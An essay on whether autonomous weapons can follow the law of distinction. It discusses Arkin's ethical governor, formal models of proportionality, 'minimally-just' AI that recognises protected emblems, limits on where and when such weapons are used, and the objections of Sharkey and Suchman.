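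The order in which the module considers weapons also matters. In the published algorithm, it moves to a less effective weapon only when the current one would cause too much harm. Once the bomb had passed that test, the module did not check whether a Hellfire would have spared the taxi. The missile might well have failed to stop the convoy. But the Protocol requires attackers to take feasible precautions in their choice of weapons so as to minimise incidental harm, and a legal adviser would probably want to see the comparison.

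### Where the sorting happens

Both scenarios begin after the target has been classified. The governor's rules take "Target discriminated" as one of their input assertions, and none of them works out whether it is true. Dennis and Fisher quote the team's acknowledgement that it is "a major assumption" of the research that machines can discriminate targets accurately "despite the fog of war", and note that the case studies supply the necessary information at the start.

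Suppose the perception software classes the armed shepherd near the village as a combatant with a certainty of 0.95, and the threshold for "combatant" is 0.9. He is inside the kill zone, there is no hospital or cemetery nearby, and the rules of engagement require attacks on enemy fighters. Every check favours firing, so the weapon kills the shepherd even though its logic has worked correctly. Adding the whole of Article 50 to the rules would not have saved him, because the interpreter would have applied the article to the same mistaken label.

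The algorithm handles surrender similarly. If a target has surrendered or been wounded, it changes his status to noncombatant and notifies friendly forces to take him prisoner. That is the right response to someone who has surrendered, but this step depends on something else having already recognized the surrender.

Direct participation in hostilities raises the problem in another form. Because the prohibitions are inviolable, a programmer has to write any exception into the rule's condition, for instance "do not attack if the target is a civilian and is not directly participating in hostilities". This is easy to write, but the evidence module then has to supply a new assertion, "is directly participating in hostilities", and the legal question of when that assertion is true is as hard as before.

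So the governor encodes what to do once something else has classified the targets. This is still useful. An enemy convoy is a lawful target, but bombing it from the wrong point could destroy a hospital, and the governor can prevent that. The certainty threshold also lets engineers build in the legal presumption that a person whose status is in doubt is a civilian. They can do this by setting the threshold high for "combatant", though they would still have to choose the number.

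The same gap appeared when Arkin adapted the governor for non-military use. People with early Parkinson's disease can lose control of their facial muscles, so their carers miss the usual signs of feeling and the relationship can suffer. Arkin's later robot intervenes when, for example, the patient or carer begins to yell. It takes its rules from occupational therapy guides instead of the laws of war. But Arkin told Weng that "the hard part" is recognising when someone's dignity is at stake.

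Dennis and Fisher found something similar in the other systems they surveyed. The case studies either use very simple ways of gathering evidence or rely on an "oracle" that supplies the facts in a suitable form. They regard evidence gathering as under-explored. They propose a central arbiter that applies the ethical rules, with a separate evidence-gathering program for each ethical feature of a situation. That division seems sensible, but for a weapon somebody would still have to build the program that recognises civilians.

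### Is the governor an explicit ethical agent?

Dennis and Fisher restrict their survey to systems that are explicitly ethical in Moor's sense, meaning that they "reason explicitly about ethical concepts". The governor qualifies because it holds records that state prohibitions from the laws of war, and its interpreter works through them to reach a verdict. Dennis and Fisher add that explicit agents, in Moor's scheme, should be able to justify their choices, and the governor can identify the rule that prohibited an attack on the soldiers in the cemetery. This test doesn't depend on the quality of the sensors, so a governor attached to a broken camera would still be an explicit ethical agent.

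Dyrkolbotn and colleagues, who give their verdict of "implicit" in a footnote, say that designers typically produce implicit agents by removing unethical actions from the pool the machine can choose from. The governor works this way, and nobody relies on the vehicle's own choice of targets to keep it within the law. In the funeral scenario, the vehicle's control software tried to bomb the mourners, but the governor kept it within the law. The governor has no discretion about what the rules mean, because the same rules and assertions always produce the same result.

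One verdict follows from the representation test and the other from the reliance test, so neither is a mistake. But the footnote is open to question, because Dyrkolbotn and colleagues also connect implicit agency with a guarantee. A maker could guarantee that the governor will block any attack when the evidence module reports a cultural landmark nearby, but not that it will block every attack on a civilian, since that depends on perception. So the vehicle does not seem to be an implicit agent with respect to civilians. On their view, mistaking a shepherd for a soldier would not make it an explicit agent either, because a sensor error is not an autonomous judgement about what the law requires.

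Moor expects an explicit agent to identify ethical information as well as process it, but the governor depends on other software to identify most of it. The term "explicit ethical agent" fairly describes the governor as a component, but it would be misleading for the whole weapon, at least if it suggested that the weapon could tell who was a civilian.

### Later models of the law of targeting

More recent work starts from the procedure that military commanders already follow. NATO and American commanders choose targets through a cycle that runs from analysing goals and possible targets to selecting a weapon, carrying out the attack and assessing the result. Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, in *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, identify the legal tests in this cycle and put several of them into symbols. An option $D$ is a combination of a target, a weapon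 and a way of delivering it. $MA$ is the military advantage that the attacker expects from the option, and $IH$ is the incidental harm to civilians. The main tests are:

- **Choice of target.** If two targets offer about the same advantage, attack the one with the lower $IH$.
- **Proportionality.** An option is legal only if $\frac{IH}{MA} \leq p$, where $p$ marks the point at which harm becomes excessive.
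- **Minimisation.** Choose the option with the lowest $\frac{IH}{MA}$.

Suppose that $IH$ is the expected number of civilian deaths, that someone has scored the advantage of each option, and that $p$ is 0.6.

| Option | Incidental harm | Military advantage | Ratio | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | Proportionate |
| B | 4 | 10 | 0.4 | Proportionate, and selected |
| C | 9 | 10 | 0.9 | Illegal |

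The model picks B, which kills four civilians, over A, which kills one, a surprising result for a test called minimisation. Kwik and colleagues defend the ratio by arguing that the law requires only what is feasible, so a commander may reject a less deadly option that gives up too much military advantage. Lawyers could reasonably disagree about how far that permission goes, but the formula at least makes clear exactly what is in dispute.

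None of these formulas tests for distinction. Kwik and colleagues place distinction at the target analysis stage, but they give no formula for it and do not list it among the system's modules. They say that distinguishing combatants from civilians may be very difficult to implement, but they expect modules for easier tasks, such as distinguishing military from civilian aircraft, in the near future.

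A fuller version of the model does include distinction. In *Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law*, Zurek, Kwik and van Engers (2023) add a function that removes every option aimed at an unlawful target, such as a civilian building or a person *hors de combat*. They assume for the sake of the paper that the function is "granted", and note that it would need sophisticated recognition of objects and situations. Arkin made the same assumption fourteen years earlier.

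They put most of their effort into what happens next. Since nobody knows in advance exactly what an attack will do, the system lists the results that have a reasonable chance of occurring and weights each by its probability. If $s$ is the situation and $d$ an option, the expected score on a value $v$, such as military advantage or the welfare of civilians, is

$$ev_{s,d} = \sum_{r} p(r \mid s, d)\, v(r)$$

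where $r$ runs over those results. The legal tests then operate on the expected scores.

Someone still has to decide how much a given result is worth. Any commander would rather cause five civilian deaths than ten, but commanders may disagree about whether it is worse to destroy a museum full of art or a hotel with guests inside. The legal test allows for this disagreement because it is based on what a reasonable attacker would have decided, but a program needs a number. Zurek and colleagues suggest getting the numbers from a formula or from a learning system trained on examples that people have scored, or leaving the evaluation to a commander. They call this evaluation the model's key technical and moral challenge and probably its most controversial element.

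They propose a hybrid to solve the problem of transparency. Learned software can recognise objects and predict results, but the legal tests stay in explicit rules that a person can inspect. They object that Arkin's design was purely rule-based, could not connect to learned systems and dealt with morality more than law. The hybrid suits current technology better, since the perception software in any such weapon would almost certainly be a neural network. It also makes the explicit rules depend on the output of that network, which is the least transparent part of the system.

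The 2023 paper contains an unintended illustration of why inspection matters. It replaces incidental harm with a score for civilian welfare that falls as harm rises, and it prints the proportionality test as

$$ev_{MA} \leq p \cdot ev_{Civ}$$

If two attacks would do the same harm to civilians, so that the right-hand side is 5 for both, an attack with an expected advantage of 2 passes the test and one with an advantage of 10 fails. This is backwards, because greater advantage should make the same harm easier to justify, as it does in the earlier paper. The error is presumably a slip, but a programmer who copied the formula would build a weapon that rejected attacks because their expected advantage was too high. A defender of coded rules could take some comfort from this, since anyone who reads the formula carefully can find the mistake, whereas a similar mistake in a neural network could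 go unnoticed for years.

Zurek and colleagues refer readers to *Can a Military Autonomous Device Follow International Humanitarian Law?* (2022), which presents a formal model and experiments on some of the tests. Model checking, which searches a mathematical model of a program for any state that breaks a stated requirement, offers stronger assurance. Dennis and Fisher describe its use on ETHAN, a system that chose between emergency plans for unmanned aircraft. Each plan came labelled with the principles it would violate, for instance by causing a collision. The researchers verified that ETHAN would select a plan that violated a principle only if every other available plan was worse.

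That is more than anyone could prove about a human pilot. But the proof takes the labels as correct, so an equivalent proof for Arkin's governor would show only that it never permits an attack on a target *labelled* as a civilian. Nallur adds that such a proof assumes a single context that the designers have foreseen, which a battlefield rarely is. He also says that distinction and proportionality are "fundamentally difficult to assess", so they are hard to turn into constraints, and that no known governor could work out whether a response was proportionate. The later models don't really refute him, because they can apply a proportionality test only after somebody has supplied the scores and the value of $p$.

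### Matthias's objection, and what Arkin claims

The philosopher Andreas Matthias thinks a governor is the wrong model of ethics, so better formulas would not help. *Algorithmic moral control of war robots* (2011) begins by comparing the ethical governor to Watt's governor for the steam engine. A mill owner fitted Watt's governor because he wanted his engine to run at a steady speed. An army wants its robot to destroy targets, and the ethical governor hinders this. Matthias argues that this clash of interests makes effective control impossible in the form Arkin proposes.

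"Impossible" is too strong, since armies do accept legal limits on their soldiers, partly for their own reasons. But the worry still has some merit. Every rule in the governor can be switched off, and the design allows operator overrides. The two-key permission for changing the laws of war suggests that Arkin saw the temptation, but the people who hold the keys would presumably belong to the army that wants to fire.

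Matthias also objects to treating ethics as error correction, in which a device detects a departure from the correct action and cancels it. He thinks this leaves out conscience and dissent. Arkin's wider architecture does include a mechanism that Arkin compares to guilt. If an attack does more damage than predicted, the robot becomes less likely to release that weapon again in similar circumstances, and may eventually stop attacking altogether. This could save lives, but the mechanism responds only to damage beyond the prediction, so it would not restrain a robot with unjust rules as long as its predictions were accurate.

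He also complains that Arkin confuses laws, rules of just war, rules of engagement and moral rules. The prototype partly supports this complaint. Its prohibitions include one from the laws of war that protects hospitals and one from the rules of engagement that forbids attacks outside the mission's boundaries. A commander may redraw those boundaries but has no authority to change the protection of hospitals. Each record states where its rule came from, but this is only for human readers, because the interpreter does not use that field.

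Reisener and Lehr (2012), in *Wir müssten schon über ein alternatives Universum reden*, record an example that Matthias drew from Arkin's book. The book quotes rules of engagement for the Kosovo conflict that protect civilians and civilian objects but also make enemy aircraft legitimate targets when they fly in the enemy's own airspace. Matthias reads the rule on aircraft as covering airliners, and concludes that the rules contradict each other and can't guide a machine. The governor can resolve this particular contradiction because it checks prohibitions first. A ban on attacking civilian objects would override an obligation to attack aircraft, but only if the evidence module had recognised the airliner as civilian.

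His political objections are harder to answer with software. He told Reisener and Lehr that a small group of officers writes the rules of engagement in secret, and that only a few developers know what the code will do. He would want the code to be public and the moral components to be designed by independent outsiders. Human soldiers' orders are secret too, so secrecy can't be a special reason to reject machines. But a soldier can read an unlawful order and refuse it. He also suggests that Arkin reports success because the army funds his work, which is unfair to a team that stated its most important assumption so plainly.

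Some of this criticism does not apply to Arkin's claims, which are modest. He uses "ethical robot" chiefly to mean one that complies with human norms, including international law where it applies, and a device that reliably blocks unlawful attacks might not need a conscience to do that. He told Weng that the prototype was a proof of concept, that the team had never called it the best method, and that they did not intend it for use in the field. Communications of the ACM reported that it was unclear whether or when the Defense Department would use the system.

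Arkin also agrees that nobody can capture all the laws of war in code, let alone all of morality. His answer is to encode only the rules relevant to a narrow task. This is probably the best reply available to critics such as Schieman (2024). *LAWS and the Law* argues that following the laws of war means coping with very different kinds of rules, shifts in meaning, and reasoning that may have to draw on almost anything. In a small enough setting, programmers may be able to fix the meaning of each term in advance. Arkin's examples are clearing buildings and countering snipers. Clearing a building seems a poor choice, since families may be hiding inside and the robot would have only moments to tell them from the defenders.

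He keeps machine learning out of the robot while it is in the field because he fears that it might begin to generalise about who counts as a target. He would also restrict such systems to high-intensity fighting between states and exclude them from counter-insurgency, where fighters often dress like civilians. That would remove the robot from many of the places where it could meet an armed shepherd. The governor can check whether a target is inside a kill zone, but it has no rule for recognising an insurgency, so a commander would have to enforce that restriction.

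## The view that design and limits on use are enough

Arkin relies on commanders to keep his robots out of counter-insurgency. Some philosophers and military lawyers think that commanders can satisfy the rule of distinction largely through such decisions. A commander chooses whether to use a weapon at all, what sort of target it searches for, and where and for how long it searches. On this view, the weapon does not need to contain the rule, as long as it behaves predictably within those limits.

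In Moor's terms, such a weapon is an implicit ethical agent at most. A ship's gun whose target profile fits only missiles has restraint built into its design, like the cash machine with its daily limit. A weapon that strikes anything warm has no such restraint and is only an ethical impact agent. A commander could still use it lawfully against an enemy column in an empty desert, because his choice of place alone would protect civilians.

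### Who has to follow the rule

Nathan Wood argues in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2026) that the principle binds the parties to a conflict and bans indiscriminate attacks, but does not require a weapon to distinguish anything. He thinks critics such as Human Rights Watch misread it when they argue that autonomous weapons violate distinction because machines can't reliably tell soldiers from civilians. Rifles can't tell them apart either, and armies use rifles lawfully because the people holding them can make the distinction. For an autonomous weapon, Wood would ask what it does reliably, what it does badly, and whether a particular use would put civilians at unlawful risk.

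Wood also complains that critics define autonomous weapons broadly but argue as if they had defined them narrowly. Human Rights Watch accepts the standard definition, which covers homing torpedoes and the guns that shoot down missiles. Yet Noel Sharkey, a critic Wood quotes, wrote in 2010 that no autonomous robot had the properties needed to discriminate between combatants and civilians. A gun that fires only at missiles doesn't need those properties. This is a good reply to claims about all autonomous weapons, but critics can restate those claims for weapons that target people. The Red Cross already proposes a ban in that narrower form.

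Wood's main example is an enemy headquarters in a city. Between five and ten civilians, such as cleaners and secretaries, work there among the soldiers, and a few dozen more work in the office block next door. Wood stipulates that the headquarters is important enough that killing up to twenty civilians would be proportionate. The attacker could drop a precision-guided bomb, which would kill everyone in the building and slightly endanger the people next door, or send a small armed drone that recognises combat dress well and weapons less well. Wood expects the drone to kill all the soldiers and three to five civilians, because it will mistake some brooms for rifles and some telephone receivers for pistols.

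Wood argues that using the drone violates distinction no more than using the bomb does, even though the bomb may seem to kill civilians incidentally while the drone picks them out and shoots them. The commander would direct either weapon at the same headquarters, knowing that civilians would die. The drone itself can't violate distinction because it isn't an agent and only carries out a process, as a guided missile does. It would also kill fewer civilians than the bomb, all of whom the bomb would have killed anyway. Wood concludes that the law would normally oblige the commander to choose the drone. He acknowledges that some scholars, and on his account the International Criminal Court, would treat even the bomb as a breach, but he rejects their view because it would let an army protect any target by filling it with hostages.

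The comparison makes the moral case for the drone strong, since nobody in the building is worse off than under the bomb. The legal case is weaker because the drone's targets seem to be the people. The bomb destroys a building that is a military objective, but the drone leaves the building standing and shoots people one at a time. The Protocol requires an attacker to do everything feasible to verify that his targets are not civilians, and this commander expects some of them to be civilians.

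The classification matters more if thirty civilians work in the headquarters. The bomb would then exceed the limit of twenty deaths, so nobody could defend the drone as the alternative to a lawful bomb. If the drone still mistook about half the civilians for soldiers, it would kill about fifteen. Whether the commander may send it would depend on whether those shootings count as incidental harm or as attacks on civilians.

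Schmitt and Thurnher, two lawyers at the US Naval War College, had already made a similar case in *Out of the Loop* (2013). They separate weapons that are unlawful in themselves from lawful weapons that people use unlawfully. A biological weapon is unlawful even against soldiers, whereas a rifle is lawful, although someone could use it to shoot a prisoner. They consider most autonomous weapons lawful in themselves, like the rifle, and compare them to the Scud missiles that Iraq fired in the Gulf War of 1990–91. The Scud was too inaccurate to use lawfully against a military target in a city, but Iraq could lawfully have fired it at troops in open desert. Similarly, an army could lawfully use a weapon that cannot recognise civilians against a tank formation in a remote desert, and a navy could use one from a warship on the high seas, far from any shipping route.

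Schmitt and Thurnher accept that some weapons must be able to distinguish civilians from combatants, which critics of the argument sometimes overlook. They judge a weapon by its intended use, so they say that an anti-personnel weapon designed for cities would be unlawful in itself if it could not make this distinction. They also think it would be unlawful to leave a helpful sensor switched off. For example, if a weapon can tell military from civilian aircraft, its user must activate that ability wherever civilian aircraft might be present.

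Both sides of this dispute also compare machines with people. Schmitt and Thurnher insist that an autonomous weapon may not be held to a higher legal standard than one that a person operates. They cite the crew of the USS Vincennes, who in 1988 shot down an Iranian airliner that they believed was diving to attack, although the ship's computers correctly showed it climbing. The case shows that human judgement can be less accurate than an instrument reading, but an instrument that measures altitude correctly may be no use for recognising that a shepherd is a civilian.

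Schmitt began an earlier reply to Human Rights Watch with the saying that a sword is never a killer, only a tool in the killer's hands. The saying fits a weapon whose behaviour its user can foresee, but it fits a loitering weapon less well, because a loitering weapon keeps searching for targets after its user has left.

### Compliance and assurance

The philosopher George Lucas thinks talk of ethical machines has confused the debate. "We neither want nor need our unmanned systems to be ethical," Lucas (2013) writes in *Legal and Ethical Precepts Governing Emerging Military Technologies*. He argues that we need safe, reliable machines whose programming conforms to the law and to the rules of engagement. His test is whether a machine complies at least as well as people doing similar tasks in similar circumstances, measured against benchmarks set beforehand.

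A weapon with Arkin's governor could pass the test, and so could a ship's gun with no rules in it. The test therefore doesn't favour implicit agents, and the choice between implicit and explicit agents becomes a question of engineering. A machine has no beliefs or intentions, so it can't commit a war crime, but Lucas would prosecute designers and manufacturers who wilfully ignore his precepts. He also would not let anyone leave the decision to attack to a machine without human oversight. This makes his position stricter than Wood's, at least if oversight means that someone is watching when the weapon fires.

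Moor thought implicit agents were too little to settle for. Dennis and Slavkovik, in *Machines That Know Right And Cannot Do Wrong* (2018), think implicit agents are clearly better where we can build them. Developers can evaluate an implicit agent's moral choices while they are building it, and can give assurances about what it will do. Explicit agents become the only option when the setting is too complex or unpredictable for that.

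Dennis and Slavkovik explain why the question is fairly new. Industrial robots have long been strong enough to injure people, but factories put them in a "work envelope", a segregated space that only trained staff may enter. Machines that shared space with people, such as automated pool cleaners, were too weak to hurt them. Self-driving cars are dangerous and share our space. Developers also now adapt off-the-shelf software to so many settings that they can no longer deal with every ethical problem in advance.

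Limits on an autonomous weapon's use are meant to restore the work envelope. This is roughly possible in a stretch of open sea that merchant ships avoid, but not in a town, because an army can't make the residents or its enemy observe the boundary.

Even a formal check in advance can mislead if it assumes the wrong surroundings. Dennis and Slavkovik describe a robot that simulates the results of its actions so that it can, for instance, intercept someone walking into danger. Researchers modelled it on a five-by-five grid and calculated how likely it was to rescue the person. The figures differed greatly from those in physical experiments, largely because the modelled environment differed from the real one. Similarly, an assurance that a weapon will spare civilians is worth little if it assumes an empty desert and the real desert has a road through it.

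Dennis and Slavkovik describe choices for a designer, who may have been told to build something. When a setting is too complex for an implicit agent, a commander can also choose not to send an autonomous weapon there.

### What each safeguard secures

The simplest safeguard is a target profile for objects that are military by nature. Anti-radiation missiles home in on radar signals, some anti-tank weapons search for armoured vehicles with high-frequency radar, and missile defences identify targets by speed and heading. Distinction then mainly requires recognising objects, without judging a person's intentions or membership. But civilian radar stations also emit signals, and some anti-tank weapons respond to sounds or ground vibrations that a bulldozer or tractor can produce. Wood replies that these errors are foreseeable, so a commander who knows there is a building site in the area can choose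 another weapon.

A target profile for tanks doesn't cover their crews, so a tank still matches when its crew have climbed out and raised their hands in surrender. A narrow profile also misses some lawful targets. Wood notes that Russia and Ukraine have both used civilian vehicles for logistics and to carry assault troops. A commander who wants to hit such vehicles has a reason to widen the profile until it covers ordinary traffic.

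Limits on where and when a weapon operates protect people whom the profile does not. Schmitt and Thurnher say that a weapon unable to recognise civilians must be able to stay within its area, either because it lacks the range to leave or because an operator has programmed the boundary. It arguably needs a time limit as well, since few places remain free of civilians. Limited fuel is more dependable than a programmed boundary, which works only if the weapon can determine its position. An enemy may interfere with its satellite navigation, so Schmitt and Thurnher recommend a backup that calculates position from the weapon's own movements.

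These limits also depend on what the commander knew at the start. Schmitt and Thurnher mention a crewless ship that DARPA, the American military research agency, was designing to hunt submarines for up to ninety days. At first, a human would have to approve any attack. Without that requirement, the commander would be relying on a judgement about shipping that could be three months old.

Lists of protected sites cover places that nobody may attack, even inside the permitted area. Armies already keep no-strike lists, but people under pressure can fail to use them. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (Devitt, Scholz and colleagues, 2021) discusses the American strike on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Afghanistan in 2015 and the Saudi-led coalition's attacks on hospitals in Yemen. The hospitals had reported their locations and displayed a red crescent, but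 the attackers mistook them for military targets. Most of the attacks in Yemen were short-notice strikes, and the usual planning and list-checking work badly for such strikes.

A weapon with the list stored on board could check every aim point against it, even when its operators were rushed. It could block a strike on a listed hospital even if everyone in the command post believed the building was a barracks. But this check could not protect a clinic that had opened in a tent the day before, or a family sheltering in a house that no one had reported.

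Recognizing protected signs is meant to catch some of what the list leaves out. Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, call their version "minimally-just" AI, or MinAI. They contrast it with Arkin's governor, which they call maximally just because it reasons about everything that is ethically permissible, including proportionality. MinAI has a much narrower, hard-coded set of prohibitions. It checks for protected symbols and places, signs of surrender and people who are *hors de combat*, and calls off the strike if any unexpectedly appear at the target.

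MinAI can prevent an attack but can't order one. Galliott and Scholz therefore think it carries less risk of introducing fatal errors than a system that weighs competing considerations, and they regard developing it as a moral obligation. MinAI resembles Moor's cockpit device that warns of nearby ground, except that it acts on the warning. In one demonstration, Devitt and colleagues used a standard object-detection network to detect the red crosses on tents and trucks in video of a mobile military hospital. Other images from their trials show a person with a white flag, a person with hands behind their head, and two people with raised hands and a rifle lying away from them. These images show that the idea is feasible in some conditions, but not how often the system would fail in battle.

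Dust and darkness can hide a protective emblem such as the red cross, and an infrared sensor may not register its colours. In *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem*, Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues (2023) propose an emblem that other kinds of sensor could read. They argue that the operator of a weapon launched from far away may be unable to see an emblem at the point of impact, so the weapon would have to detect it and either self-destruct or ask a person to abort.

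The enemy may also paint red crosses on its tanks. Devitt and colleagues answer that good software would detect the tank's shape under the cross and flag the conflict. Galliott and Scholz point out that misusing the emblem is illegal, and that people could check suspicious sites with the Red Cross. They also restrict MinAI to *unexpected* signs, so if planners have already decided that a marked site is a lawful target, the weapon will not override that decision. This restriction prevents some deception, but it also means that MinAI guards against mistakes and not against a commander who intends to bomb a hospital.

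A more basic limitation is that most civilians display no protective sign. MinAI lets an attack proceed unless it detects a sign that the target is protected, whereas the law presumes that a person of doubtful status is a civilian. This matters less in the system that Galliott and Scholz describe, because the target data come from outside the weapon and someone has presumably checked them. If engineers added MinAI to a weapon that chose its own targets, it would spare a fighter with his hands up or a medic wearing an armband, but it would have no basis for sparing a shepherd who displayed no such sign.

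### A naval radar and a man with a rifle

A drone that attacks armed men in a town has a person holding a rifle as its target profile. A missile that attacks one type of naval radar in a stretch of open sea needs a profile that specifies a military signal, because merchant ships carry radar too.

Let $r$ be the number of protected people or objects that come into the area and match the profile each hour, and $T$ the number of hours for which the weapon is active. If $r$ stays constant, the expected number of wrong matches is

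$$E = rT$$

A narrower profile or a smaller area reduces $r$, and a time limit reduces $T$. The figures below are invented, but the difference between them is plausible.

| | Missile at sea | Drone in a town |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Protected matches per hour ($r$) | 0.001 | 20 |
| Time active ($T$) | 6 hours | 10 minutes |
| Expected wrong matches ($E$) | 0.006 | 3.3 |

The commander would have to switch the drone off after about one second to bring its figure down to the missile's. A limit that short would make the drone useless, so almost all the improvement has to come from a better profile. The figures are for matches, not deaths, and a single mistake at sea could kill a whole crew, but that would not make up for a difference this large.

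Wood suggests a better profile for irregular wars, in which fighters and civilians may wear the same clothes and carry the same guns. The weapon would treat everyone as a civilian until they did something that amounted to direct participation in hostilities, such as aiming at friendly troops. Wood accepts that it would miss lookouts, people laying bombs and people directing mortar fire by telephone, although all of them may be lawful targets.

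Wood's proposal would protect the shepherd for as long as he merely carries his rifle. It would also require the machine to recognise what a man is doing with his gun and whom he is pointing it at. Wood thinks object recognition can largely handle this and that such a weapon would be unlikely to hit protected people, but he offers no measurements. The weapon might, for example, mistake the shepherd for an attacker if he aimed at a wolf on a hillside where soldiers were also standing.

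The two cases fit Dennis and Slavkovik's division quite well. At sea, designers can decide nearly everything in advance, so an implicit agent may be enough. In the town, the weapon would have to interpret conduct that nobody could fully list beforehand. Schmitt and Thurnher would agree that limits alone don't make the drone lawful, since it is meant for use among civilians but can't tell who they are.

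### When the facts or the limits change

Even if a commander sets every limit correctly, a target may become protected after launch. For surrender, Wood answers that the law requires a clear expression of intent, so a machine only has to recognise raised hands or a white flag. For wounds, he relies on the Rendulic rule from the trials after the Second World War, under which tribunals judge a commander on the information reasonably available to him at the time. An infantryman clearing a trench can see and hear that a man is helpless, but a pilot strafing the same trench can't, and the law does not require him to know.

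This reply could reward ignorance, because a commander who sends a weapon with poor sensors will have less information to answer for. Wood disagrees, saying that a weapon's limitations excuse nobody and instead restrict where people may use it. He also concedes in a note that a weapon guaranteed to kill every enemy combatant would violate the ban on fighting so as to leave no survivors. An autonomous weapon must therefore have some means of recognising people who are *hors de combat*, or its user must deploy it in a way that avoids the problem, such as in a single strike. So a weapon that keeps attacking the same group of soldiers would need some of the recognition that limits on use were supposed to make unnecessary.

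Lists of protected sites also go out of date. Devitt and colleagues propose a shared digital network on which hospitals and aid groups could post their positions, along with beacons that weapons could detect. Frequent updates would help, but they need a communications link, and one reason for making a weapon autonomous is that the enemy may jam that link. A weapon out of contact has only the list it carried at launch. Reporting a location is also dangerous if the army receiving it wants to bomb hospitals. Devitt and colleagues cite evidence that Russia and Syria deliberately attacked medical facilities, and suggest encryption so that aid groups can choose who receives their messages. Encryption doesn't help if the hostile army is the one that needs the locations to avoid hitting those sites.

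Schmitt and Thurnher give good reason to think that military pressure may also loosen the limits themselves. They think the United States will probably abandon its practice of keeping a person in the loop for lethal decisions. Remote control takes many people (they cite an estimate of at least 55 for a Predator drone), enemies can jam it, and combat may become too fast for human operators. The same pressures favour longer missions over wider areas. Wood's own view allows for this, because he thinks a mission of great strategic importance can justify using a very limited weapon despite the risk to civilians.

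Defenders can reply that a commander who unlawfully relaxes the limits is responsible for the result, as he would be with artillery. That is a good answer to the charge that the weapon is illegal, but a less convincing defence of the claim that limits are *enough*, because a weapon with no internal rules has no other safeguard once its user removes the limits. Coded rules share part of this weakness, since somebody can also switch off the prohibitions in Arkin's governor.

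Some limits are harder to loosen than others. A missile whose only sensor detects radar signals can't home in on riflemen, whatever its commander orders, although the commander could still fire it at a port full of civilian radars. A drone with a camera and a rifle may need only a new target profile to go from attacking uniformed soldiers to attacking anyone with a gun.

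## The view that the rule cannot be turned into code

An armed drone might need only a new target profile to attack everyone who carries a gun. Noel Sharkey, the critic whom Wood quotes, doubts that anyone could write a profile limited to lawful targets. In *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, Sharkey (2012) says that robots lack adequate sensors, a definition of a civilian that a programmer could use, and battlefield awareness or common sense. Better cameras and image recognition could make up for poor sensors, but they wouldn't provide a definition or common sense.

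Sharkey's example is the Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition. It picks up a radar signal, checks it against a database of friendly radars, and dives on the radar if it finds no match. Sharkey calls this a weak form of discrimination because the Harpy can't distinguish a radar at an anti-aircraft station from one on the roof of a school. The school case may not show a failure of discrimination, since an air-defence radar on a school roof may still be a military objective, and the danger to the children would then be a matter of proportionality. But if it were a weather radar, the Harpy would be attacking a civilian object, even though its sensor had worked correctly.

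### A negative definition

Sharkey compares a computer program to a knitting pattern. A computer can carry out any procedure that someone can write in a programming language, but the programmer has to specify every element in enough detail. Sharkey thinks the laws of war don't provide that detail for "civilian". On his account, the 1949 Geneva Convention leaves the definition to common sense, and Additional Protocol I defines a civilian only as someone who is not a combatant.

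A negative definition is no obstacle in itself. Let $K(x)$ mean that person $x$ belongs to the armed forces or to one of the related groups listed in Article 50. Then

$$\text{Civilian}(x) \iff \neg K(x)$$

and a program that can test for $K$ needs only the word "not" to test for civilians. The barrier at a staff car park works in this way when it stays down for any car that isn't on its list. Nobody has to tell it what an unauthorised car looks like.

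The result therefore depends on $K$. A clerk with complete rolls of both armies could settle most cases by looking up names, and so could a very simple program. The weapon watching the village can't, because it has only a picture of a man, not his name, and the enemy is unlikely to share its rolls. For regular armies, then, Sharkey seems to put the difficulty in the wrong place, since the definition is usable but applying it requires facts that a camera can't capture.

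Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies how people work with machines, words the complaint better in *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction* (2016). She says that we have no definition of a civilian that engineers could translate into a *recognition* algorithm. Such an algorithm starts from sensor readings, so it needs a description of how civilians look or behave, and the law doesn't provide one.

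The definition also causes trouble with irregular forces. In *Wishful Mnemonics and Autonomous Killing Machines*, Sharkey and Suchman (2013) mention disputes over whom the Geneva Conventions protect, in which people disagreed about who counts as a "combatant". Suppose a militia has no uniforms, shares members with a political party and has no clear chain of command. Lawyers could have all the facts about one of its men and still disagree about $K(x)$.

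The title of that paper comes from Drew McDermott, an AI researcher at Yale. He warned that programmers who name a piece of code UNDERSTAND may come to believe that it understands, and suggested calling it G0034 to see whether anyone was still convinced. Sharkey and Suchman apply the warning to the "guilt" in Arkin's architecture, which they say works much like a thermostat. The warning applies at least as well to TargetDiscriminated, a condition in the governor's rule about cemeteries. If Arkin had called that condition G0034, the rule would work the same way, but nobody would think that the rule itself could discriminate.

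### Situational awareness

Sharkey's point about common sense doesn't depend on the definition. He says that even a machine that could reliably tell uniforms from ordinary clothes would lack the reasoning that discrimination requires. He suspects that human-level discrimination is "computationally intractable", which would mean that no computer could do it in a practical amount of time. He gives no proof and admits in a note that an unexpected breakthrough could change his mind.

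Suchman gives more of an argument. Nobody can know in advance exactly what a soldier will face, so an order never lists all the conditions under which it applies. Armies rely on soldiers to judge on the spot whether it does. Suchman calls this vagueness strategic because it lets one short rule serve in many situations. A machine's designers, however, must specify the conditions for each action unambiguously. They can't find these conditions in the law of war, because the law presupposes an ability to read situations that it "does not, and cannot, fully specify".

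She borrows a distinction from the computer scientist David Parnas, who wrote in the 1980s about the American plan for a defence against nuclear missiles. A program can carry out its specification correctly even when the system fails to recognise whether the specification applies. For instance, a weapon may be programmed to stop attacking a position when its defenders surrender, and do so without fault whenever its software detects a white flag. If the defenders have no flag and send out an old man with a tablecloth, a soldier would probably understand that they were surrendering, but the weapon would keep attacking and massacre them even though its program was correct.

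Schieman shows that a reader may need to know much more than the words of a legal text to interpret it. The Hague Regulations of 1907 forbid killing or wounding enemies "treacherously", and lawyers have generally read this as a ban on assassination, which few people would guess from the words alone. He also describes counter-insurgency operations in which the rules of engagement let soldiers fire on vehicles that seemed to be giving medical care but had no protective emblem. Fighters had often used such vehicles to recover weapons and intelligence. Yet ambulances are protected so that help can reach the wounded, and that reason applied to some of these vehicles too.

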